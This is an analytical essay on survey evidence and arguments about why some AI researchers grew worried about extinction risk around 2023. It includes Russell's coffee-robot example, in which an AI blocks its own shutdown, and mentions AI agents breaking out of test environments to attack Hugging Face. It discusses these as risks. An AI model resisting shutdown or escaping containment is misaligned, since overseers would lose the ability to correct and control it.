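The surveys are much better at detecting a change in the whole field than a change in part of it. Only 149 people answered the main extinction question in 2022, and their answers varied widely. With samples of this size, the observed rise of half a percentage point is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four.

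The flat average doesn't rule out a real rise in concern among a minority. Suppose one researcher in 20 had raised their estimate from 5% to 35% and nobody else had changed. The mean would have risen by 1.5 points, too little for these surveys to detect, and the median would probably have stayed at 5%. But among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts tried to contact, that would be a thousand newly alarmed people, far more than enough to sign an open letter. Bengio and Roger Grosse, the colleague Hinton had emailed that February, both took part in the 2023 survey and let AI Impacts publish their names, but their answers counted no more than anyone else's.

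The average would also stay flat if some people became more worried while others became less worried, for example because they grew tired of hearing about extinction.

AI Impacts asked different people each time, so the average could change without anyone changing their mind. In 2023 the typical respondent had worked in their area for five years, so about half had entered it after the 2016 survey. The 2023 survey also added four new venues, but this is less of a problem because Grace and colleagues found that people from those venues had similar opinions to people from the two original conferences.

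Where respondents studied could matter too, since those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people about 11 years earlier than the others did. But even a rise of 20 percentage points in their share of the sample would account for only about two of the 13 years.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, came closest to following individual researchers over time. In autumn 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, and they could match 49 replies to the same people's earlier answers. Between 2016 and 2019, the year by which those 49 people collectively gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076.

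This change is as large as the one between 2022 and 2023 but in the opposite direction, and with only 49 people it is not statistically significant. A new sample of researchers, surveyed at the same time with a slightly different definition, gave 2060, almost the same as the 2016 result. So the best data on individuals from before ChatGPT shows no sign that researchers were already shortening their timelines, although they had become more optimistic about some tasks. For instance, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had said 2059.

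Zhang and colleagues also found a median probability of 2% for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2019, compared with 5% in the surveys before and after. The median is easily affected by whether people who think the risk is small write 1%, 2% or 5%, so this difference isn't good evidence that concern fell and then rose.

Nobody appears to have surveyed the same group of researchers in both 2022 and 2023, so we can't tell from surveys what share of the field changed its mind that year.

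### How can 3% and 5% both be right?

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London ran a larger survey with a very different result. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI-related papers to an online archive since 2020, some of whom apply AI in other sciences or study its social effects. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

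The team sorted the 3,718 answers into categories by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% that mentioned hype.

The 3% is the share of researchers who named extinction, while AI Impacts' 5% is the median probability researchers gave it. If every researcher thought extinction had a 5% chance but worried more about misinformation, the median would be 5% and nobody would name extinction. If 3% were certain of extinction and the rest thought it impossible, 3% would name it and the median would be zero.

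The London question also mostly measured which harms came to mind first, and those are likely to be harms that are already happening or that a researcher's own work might contribute to.

AI Impacts' respondents had similar priorities. In 2023, AI Impacts asked them how much concern each of 11 possible problems with AI deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Few would probably have said extinction if asked for their single greatest worry.

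The 3.4% is also a narrow count, because the London team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). An answer could belong to up to three categories, so these may overlap, but together with existential risk they cover at most 12% of answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. Even 12% is a small minority, though some people with catastrophic worries would have been counted in other categories. Bengio's first reasons for concern after the pause letter, for example, were about bad actors, and an answer like that would have counted as malicious use.

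This result is further evidence against the idea that fear spread throughout the field. A year after the extinction statement, extinction was not the main worry of most researchers. But the team asked the question only once, so we don't know whether the figure was lower in 2022.

In the London survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey did not define, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. But those who agreed were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Expecting very capable AI seems to make some researchers more worried and others more eager, which could be why the average estimate of extinction risk didn't rise when timelines became shorter.

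### The dispute over methods

Each team has criticised the other's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues objected that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain researchers are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also pointed out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

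Other researchers had made similar complaints when the 2023 results came out, as reported in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face said AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics, and suggested people with less email or stronger opinions were more likely to reply. The article also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that considers AI an existential threat.

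Grace replied to most of these points in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have joined or refused because of the extinction questions. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought little or very little about it, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 5%.

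That last result is strong evidence against the charge that activists inflated the median. But someone who chose "very little" was agreeing with a description like "I can't remember thinking about this". If that person then gives a 5% chance of extinction, they have probably made up the number on the spot. It may be a sensible guess, but it is hardly a belief they could have changed between 2022 and 2023.

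People who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Neither result shows that thinking about the risk makes people worried, since worried people have more reason to think about it.

Other evidence also suggests the estimates are unreliable. AI Impacts asked one group for the chance that future AI advances cause extinction or something similar, and another group for the chance that this happens because people can't control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Yet in 2023 the second group gave higher estimates, with a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10%, compared with 16.2% and 5% for the first group. Mentioning a cause, as van Erven wanted, apparently made extinction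 seem more likely.

The timeline answers have the same weakness. The dates for AI doing every task and for AI automating every occupation are about 70 years apart, though the two achievements are nearly the same. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Respondents even expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics slightly later than it would do every task better than people.

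An experiment by other researchers suggests that how the question is asked is a bigger problem. They gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace thinks this is unlikely to explain the 5%, because a researcher who meant a tiny number but felt obliged to write a whole percentage would choose 0% or 1%.

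These objections weaken the 5% as an estimate of the danger much more than they weaken the comparison between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts used almost identical wording in both years, so a question that exaggerated the risk in 2023 should have exaggerated it in 2022 as well. The gap between the two ways of asking for dates should also have affected both years similarly, since AI Impacts gave them equal weight each time. Participation is a more serious problem for the comparison, because the kind of researcher willing to answer a survey on the future of AI may have changed after ChatGPT. The flat average could hide a fall in concern if worried researchers had become keener to reply, or a rise if they had become busier and replied less.

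Grace in turn criticised the London survey for its response rate, which she put at 4%, against 15% for hers. She said that the team did not appear to have tried to reduce or measure the bias from people who didn't reply, and objected that it had left out 20% of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues gave a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited, so Grace's figure is the better one for comparison. The team left out completed surveys because the respondents had not ticked a consent box, so the exclusions are less suspicious than they sound.

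The London team's main finding is that few researchers name extinction first. A low response rate weakens that finding less than it would weaken a precise estimate. The true figure could be 20%, say, only if researchers with that worry were much less likely to reply than everyone else, and it is hard to see why they would be.

### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024. The headline of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that timelines had shortened again.

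Opinion about slowing AI development may have changed more. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023 only 35% had preferred slower progress, though that question was about AI in general. If the difference is real, much of the field moved towards Hinton and Bengio's position well after the publicity of 2023, and with three more years of evidence.

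Future changes in researchers' views should be easier to study because the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, includes the panel among its expert surveys. But the panel's published results date from 2025, so they don't show what its members thought before ChatGPT.

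## Why did other leading researchers see the same models and stay unworried?

The AI Impacts surveys suggest that many researchers shortened their timelines in 2023 without becoming more worried about extinction. LeCun stayed unworried, as did Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning group. Both could use GPT-4 when Hinton and Bengio could. A few other researchers had been worried since long before GPT-4. GPT-4 alone therefore can't explain who was worried at the end of 2023, so we need to look at other differences between these people.

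### Worried before the language models

Stuart Russell, whose book Bengio read around 2019, was already warning about AI in 2014, four years before OpenAI built its first GPT model. His argument is about any machine that competently pursues a fixed goal.

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short reply to fears of this kind. It argued that people want to dominate others because evolution gave them a survival instinct, and that AI has no such instinct because it never had to evolve. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and others argued with him. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different goals have reason to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

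Russell's example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose success is worth 1 to the robot, and someone switches it off on the way with probability p. If the robot leaves that person alone, its expected value is 1 − p. If it first stops them from reaching the switch, its expected value is 1. The second plan is better whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

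LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build such a robot would be foolish enough to give it that goal without safeguards. For example, the designer could subtract a penalty for interfering with people, so that the robot would interfere only if it gained more than the penalty. Russell doubts that designers can think of every harmful shortcut in advance and set the right penalty for each.

LeCun and Russell already disagreed in 2019, for reasons unrelated to language models. Bengio took part in that debate and knew both sides, yet he carried on with his research as before. He and LeCun had both heard the argument, so unfamiliarity with it does not explain why they disagreed in 2023.

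Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is closer to Hinton and Bengio because he changed his mind at about the same time. In June 2022 he published examples of GPT-3 giving confident answers to nonsense questions, including one about when the Golden Gate Bridge had crossed Egypt for the second time. He took this as a sign that it understood nothing. A year later he told an interviewer that some of his most basic beliefs were collapsing and that machines might soon eclipse people. He had not expected a network in which information flows in only one direction to think deeply, but the newer models seemed to do so.

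Like Bengio, Hofstadter named a belief he had held and the observation that overturned it. But he is an imperfect example of someone who became worried about AI risk because of the models of 2023. His former student Melanie Mitchell wrote that he had told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that progress in AI terrified him. He was also distressed that human minds would seem less special, which is a different worry from extinction.

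### What LeCun thinks language models lack

Hinton told Lambert that his disagreement with LeCun was about whether ChatGPT understands what it says. LeCun did think that language models understand much less than they appear to, and in January 2024 he gave TIME a calculation to explain why. Developers train a large model on about 10 trillion words or pieces of words. At two bytes each, this is 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes per second. The child has therefore received

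16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes,

which is more than 50 times as much. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from experience of the world and that nobody has written it down, so a system trained on text lacks common sense.

The number of bytes is a poor measure of knowledge, though. A child's view changes little from one moment to the next, and children who are blind from birth acquire common sense without any visual data. The calculation shows that people have a huge source of information besides text, but it doesn't show that text is insufficient.

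LeCun was unimpressed that models need much more text than any child hears. Hinton was impressed by how much knowledge they store, which he estimated to be far more per connection than brains do. These views are compatible, because a model could be better than a brain at storing knowledge and still need that much text.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes the "world model" that LeCun would add, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. People need such a model to plan, because they imagine an action, predict its result, and look for a series of actions that leads to what they want. A pure language model produces one word after another without searching through possible plans. LeCun also thinks the prediction should leave out details that nobody could predict, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following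 each molecule.

Someone who holds this view has reason to find GPT-4's exam results less impressive than Bengio did. According to Citi Newsroom, LeCun pointed out in 2023 that AI could pass the bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a 10-year-old can learn to do in ten minutes. He concluded that AI was missing something big.

Later events count against part of LeCun's position. He told TIME that existing systems could not invent new things, but in November 2026 the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. LeCun had begun to allow for exceptions even before that proof. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that outside mathematics and software development, AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

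LeCun's theory can partly explain these exceptions. Computers can check proofs and run programs, so a system can produce many attempts and keep the ones that work. He calls this a very primitive form of search, and says a system that does it is no longer a pure language model. But if developers can add search to a language model and get new mathematics, we can't infer much from the limits of pure language models about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

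### Why LeCun and Ng expect people to stay in control

LeCun seems to disagree with Hinton and Bengio mainly about the conditional risk, and his low opinion of language models is probably not the main reason he is unworried. He told Manyika there was "no question" that machines would one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. In an undated talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he was optimistic that this could happen within 5 to 10 years, with systems other than language models. That is no later than Hinton and Bengio expected in 2023.

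His reasons for thinking the conditional risk is tiny have changed little since 2019. In *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Taylor (2023) reported his remarks at a Paris press event that June. He said that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people would not build a system they knew was unsafe. He compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because turbojets did not exist yet, but engineers later made them very reliable.

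He told TIME that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate, since the smartest people are not usually in charge. He also said that if someone built a dangerous AI, smarter and better-behaved AIs would stop it, as the police stop criminals.

The point about domination is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI will be ambitious because people are, but not to Russell, whose robot isn't ambitious. The comparison with turbojets is stronger, because nobody can design detailed safety measures for a machine that doesn't exist yet. But engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, which works only if people survive the early failures and can correct them. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for that, while Hinton and Bengio doubt it.

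Ng stayed unworried even though he agreed with Hinton about understanding. After the two talked in June 2023, Ng announced that both of them thought AI models understand the world. If the whole dispute depended on this, as Hinton had suggested to Lambert, Ng should have become worried. Instead, that autumn he accused large technology companies of exaggerating the danger of extinction to get regulations that would hurt their open-source competitors.

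Ng also tested GPT-4 by giving it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, telling it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointing out that people cause them. However he worded the request, GPT-4 never used the command, and it proposed measures such as a publicity campaign. This is good evidence against the crude fear that an AI would take its instructions literally and kill everyone, but much weaker evidence against Hinton's later version of the example, in which a very intelligent system knows what people want but takes control because that makes the job easier.

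The psychologist Gary Marcus doubts, as LeCun does, that language models really understand, but he signed the pause letter. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that AI was already doing harm and posed many real risks, but that people need not worry about extinction by 2030. So a person's opinion of language models does not reliably predict how worried they are.

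Bengio's more recent statements also suggest that beliefs about control matter a great deal. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, because his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest safety risks. He didn't need to expect powerful AI any later to feel better about it. (He had founded LawZero to develop this solution, so he might be too hopeful about it.)

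### How the same evidence can lead to different conclusions

Suppose two researchers, Anna and Ben, both thought in 2021 that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Anna thinks reasoning in words is the hard part of intelligence, so she considers a model like GPT-4 nine times as likely if human-level AI is near as if it is far off. Ben thinks the hard part is dealing with the physical world and that words are comparatively easy, so he considers such a model only 1.5 times as likely. They also disagree about how dangerous human-level AI would be.

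| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of human-level AI within 20 years, before GPT-4 | 10% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of GPT-4 | 9 | 1.5 |
| The same chance after GPT-4 | 50% | 14% |
| Conditional risk | 20% | 0.1% |
| Overall risk before GPT-4 | 2% | 0.01% |
| Overall risk after GPT-4 | 10% | 0.014% |

Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Anna now puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, while Ben still puts it near zero. Even if Anna persuaded him that the chance of human-level AI was 50%, his estimate of the overall risk would be only 0.05%. They differ mostly over how likely catastrophe is if human-level AI is built, and GPT-4 did little to change either person's view of that.

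Ben can ignore the alarm of 2023 without being stubborn or dishonest, and Anna can share it for reasons other than her friends' influence. Either of them could still be wrong. A conditional risk of 0.1% is a very confident estimate for a technology that nobody has built, and Ben would need good reasons for it.

Evidence about control should affect Ben more. Hinton cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a warning. LeCun had "zero concerns" about it, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents had done exactly what people asked, and he blamed the badly designed test environments meant to contain them.

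Russell could accept nearly all of that, since his coffee robot also does exactly what people asked. LeCun thinks competent engineers can prevent such incidents, and he may be right about this one. But people can blame almost any failure on bad design, so his confidence would be more convincing if he had said in advance what kind of incident would worry him.

### Do employers explain the split?

One popular social explanation is that LeCun was calm because Meta employed him, while Hinton and Bengio were free to worry. The table shows where each researcher worked when GPT-4 came out.

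| Researcher | Main employer in early 2023 | Worried before ChatGPT? | Worried at the end of 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Yes | Yes |
| Hofstadter | Indiana University | At times | Yes |
| Bengio | University of Montreal | Little | Yes |
| Hinton | Google | Little | Yes |
| LeCun | Meta, with a post at New York University | No | No |
| Ng | His own companies | No | No |

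These six cases fit the explanation. The three researchers who worked only at universities were all worried by the end of 2023. Of those who had held commercial jobs, only one was worried by then, and that person had already left the job. But six people are weak evidence, especially since they are famous in this dispute because of their opinions. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, so a commercial job doesn't stop people from expressing this worry.

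Changes in a researcher's views over time are more useful than the table. Bengio was at a university in both 2019 and 2023, so his employer can't explain why he changed his mind. Hinton still worked for Google when he wrote his worried email to Grosse, so his job may have affected what he said in public, but it did not keep him from becoming worried.

LeCun's departure from Meta provides a similar test. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 19 November that he was leaving to start a company. He left at the end of that year, after twelve years at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. If working at Meta had made him less worried, or kept him from voicing his worries, we would expect him to have sounded more worried after he left.

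Yann LeCun remained unworried. In May 2026 he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). In October he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Later that month, in Seoul, he repeated the comparison with jets and opposed a slowdown.

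This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that he was hiding his worries for Meta's sake, but it doesn't show that money has no influence on him. According to Oreskovic (2026), Meta was to remain a partner of his new company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion on the bet that language models are the wrong tool for building intelligent machines. He now has a financial reason to reject the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence, which he called "complete nonsense" in eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*.

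It is less obvious that AMI Labs gives LeCun a reason to deny the danger. A company with a rival design could benefit from calling language models unsafe, and he sometimes comes close to doing so. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported, he said it might be dangerous for a system to act without being able to predict the consequences. But strict regulation could be costly for any AI company, including his.

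LeCun probably would not have kept quiet about extinction risk to please Meta, since he publicly doubted its biggest investment. While Meta's chief executive was spending heavily on large language models, LeCun was telling journalists that they were not a path to human-level intelligence. He later said that staying had become "politically difficult", The Decoder reported. These disagreements may be better evidence of his independence than his departure is.

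### Are the unworried just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Some worried researchers think their colleagues are calm because those colleagues have not studied the problem. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Participants rated their familiarity with several AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

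Their opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. LeCun fits the first description well and Russell fits the second.

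Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) fairly well or very well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence that well, and they were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. This correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

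There are at least three ways to explain the correlation:

- Learning about AI safety makes people worried.
- Worried people read more about AI safety.
- The sample contained a few people who were both. Most of the safety researchers in it came from a single fellowship on AI safety. There were only about ten of them, but their answers were so far from everyone else's that they could have produced much of the correlation by themselves.

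Field also ran a small experiment relevant to the first explanation. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants then rated the statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance.

This is only weak evidence that learning about the arguments has no effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, and they read for just a few minutes. Bengio read a book by Russell and did not change course for about four years. But LeCun's case shows that familiarity with the arguments is not enough to make a researcher worried, since he had debated instrumental convergence with Russell.

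The survey is another test of the employer explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, industry respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 3.57 on average, and academics rated it at 3.27. But industry respondents were slightly less confident than academics that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so neither difference is strong evidence. If employers were the main cause of the split, we might expect a larger and more consistent gap.

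### What the two sides disagree about when they argue

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the exact points where arguments about AI diverge. They used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and split each argument into its premises. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find "root" disagreements, which would remain if the two sides settled everything else.

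Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Causal claims and forecasts together made up 66% of the root disagreements, and values only 11%. In one comparison, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible, both treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

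These results agree with what LeCun, Hinton and Russell say elsewhere, but the results can't show that evidence caused anyone's opinion. Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave in public and made no claim about why people gave those reasons. A person who was calm because of their salary, or alarmed because of their friends, would also talk about causes and forecasts.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to spend eight weeks finding out why they disagreed. The worried group were specialists recommended by people at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and in the wider effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and only two were specialists, so the results may not apply to researchers like LeCun.

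The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The project took place between the pause letter and the extinction statement, so the sceptics barely changed their estimates during two especially alarming months in the debate.

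Both the worried group and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

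The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more. This could reflect temperament, but a commenter on the institute's summary suggested that it might follow from the view they held. People who think AI might kill everyone have to explain why the future will be different from the past, while those who disagree can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. Another commenter replied that such explanations are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for needing one.

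The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected even this kind of question to close only about 5% of the gap. Another question that mattered a lot to both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

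## Did media attention and open letters spread the concern?

In 2023, newspapers and open letters gave researchers the most visible evidence of whether their peers were changing their minds. This publicity could have spread concern by drawing researchers' attention to a risk they already knew about, by leading them to copy one another, or by making it easier for them to admit a worry they had kept private.

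### Attention, copying and silence

Publicity can make people think about a risk more often without changing how likely they think it is. After ChatGPT became famous, a researcher who already put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, but seldom thought about it, might have had to discuss it every week with relatives, students and journalists.

Media coverage and open letters may have raised estimates of AI risk, because people tend to judge an event more probable when it comes to mind easily. If they then talk about it, it comes to mind more easily for those who hear them. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this loop an availability cascade. A cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*), so finding one does not show that the warning was wrong.

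An information cascade can happen even if everyone reasons carefully. Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to call AI dangerous. Each has a private impression that is right two times out of three, and can see what earlier researchers decided but not why. The first two call it dangerous. The third has the impression that it is safe, but calls it dangerous too because two impressions outweigh one. The fourth knows the third would have said this whatever their own impression was, so the fourth is in the same position, and so is everyone after. If 100 researchers end up agreeing this way, their agreement is only as much evidence as the first two impressions.

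If AI is safe, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two people both get it wrong. Counting the cases where early speakers disagree and the process starts again, the group agrees on the wrong answer one time in five. A secret poll of the same 100 private impressions would almost always give the right answer.

Kuran also studied preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their views in public because of how others would react. For example, five researchers might all be privately worried but differ in how many colleagues must speak out before they will. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on. Once the first speaks, all five end up speaking. If the second needed two instead of one, only the first would speak, even though all five would be just as worried. Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised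 almost everyone.

| What publicity did | What changed | Anonymous estimates of the risk | After the publicity fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the risk salient | Attention, and sometimes belief | The same or somewhat higher | Concern fades too |
| Started an information cascade | Belief | Higher | Concern lasts, but strong contrary news can end it quickly |
| Released private views | Willingness to speak | The same | People keep speaking while it remains acceptable |

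Extinction estimates in the AI Impacts surveys stayed flat, which is evidence against an information cascade through the whole field. The estimates fit better with researchers beginning to voice concerns they had kept private, because the 2022 answers already showed plenty of concern.

In The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the extinction statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He had organised the statement, so he had an interest in presenting it this way. But a joint statement does make it easier to voice such concerns publicly, because the organisers can collect names privately and publish them together, so nobody has to go first.

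There is also some evidence that researchers faced social disapproval for speaking about existential risk. Sara Hooker, the head of the research group Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that it was a "fringe topic" at a major machine learning conference in early May 2023. The few researchers who talked about it there said they felt marginalised. The pause letter had reached the press about five weeks earlier, so it had apparently not made the subject respectable among people who went to such conferences.

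Silence can also mislead the people who keep it. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalled knowing the arguments that AI systems might seek power and resist being shut down, but assuming that colleagues must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher decided that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". If many people had made the same assumption, the field's earlier calm was partly an information cascade as well, with each researcher treating the others' silence as evidence. Learning in 2023 that respected colleagues were worried would then have been a good reason to look at the arguments again. (This is one worried researcher's explanation of unworried colleagues, so it deserves the same caution as the biochemists' explanations of their opponents.)

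### Extinction as a good story

Critics of the warnings thought that concern about existential risk had spread because the idea made a compelling story. Will Douglas Heaven interviewed several of them for a June 2023 MIT Technology Review article, which Low (2023) reposted as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said there was "no more evidence now than there was in 1950" for the risk. "Ghost stories are contagious," she said. She suggested that this one caught on when it did because people normally have conversations only with other people, so talking to a chatbot made it seem plausible that AI was like a person, and they extrapolated from there. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, said that existential risk had "always been a good story", but he also thought people were taking AI seriously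 because they saw a sudden jump in ability as a sign of more to come.

Chollet's last point is close to an explanation from evidence, since a sudden jump is some reason to expect another. Whittaker's comparison with 1950 is too strong if it includes timelines, but more reasonable if it covers only conditional risk. Her point about conversation fits Hinton better than Bengio, since Hinton was struck by a model's explanation of a joke, while Bengio put more weight on reasoning.

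A frightening story can't by itself explain why researchers became worried in 2023, because the same story had circulated years earlier. Heaven described a wave of alarm that followed deep learning's successes between 2012 and 2015, when Stephen Hawking, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Elon Musk all warned about existential risk. Hinton discussed the subject with Nick Bostrom in 2015 and carried on with his work. Warnings from famous people were not enough to alarm him then, but in 2023 the publicity was much greater and people could try chatbots for themselves.

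Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, traced the coverage in *2023*, a Techdirt article about what she called the year of "AI panic". In June 2022 a Google engineer claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and journalists were sceptical. When ChatGPT came out that November, they wrote about topics such as students using it to cheat. Weiss-Blatt places a turning point in February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to break up his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer called it one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. News outlets then competed to publish increasingly outlandish claims, and in June TIME printed "The End of Humanity" on its cover.

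Weiss-Blatt's timeline makes the press a less likely source of Bengio's concern. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, while he was becoming increasingly impressed with it, journalists were worried about homework and not yet warning readers about extinction. Their coverage might still have led him to spend more time with chatbots. Hinton's case is less clear, because his worried email to Roger Grosse dates from the same month as Roose's article.

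The press probably had more effect on what people thought researchers believed than on what researchers actually believed. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained to VentureBeat that journalists often reported existential threats as fact, and that repetition made these threats seem normal. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, said the attention put social pressure on colleagues who worked on current harms. He found it "tempting" to draft a letter opposing the extinction statement, but decided it was better to get on with his work. If many unworried researchers made the same choice, anyone who judged the field by its open letters would have thought it more worried than it was.

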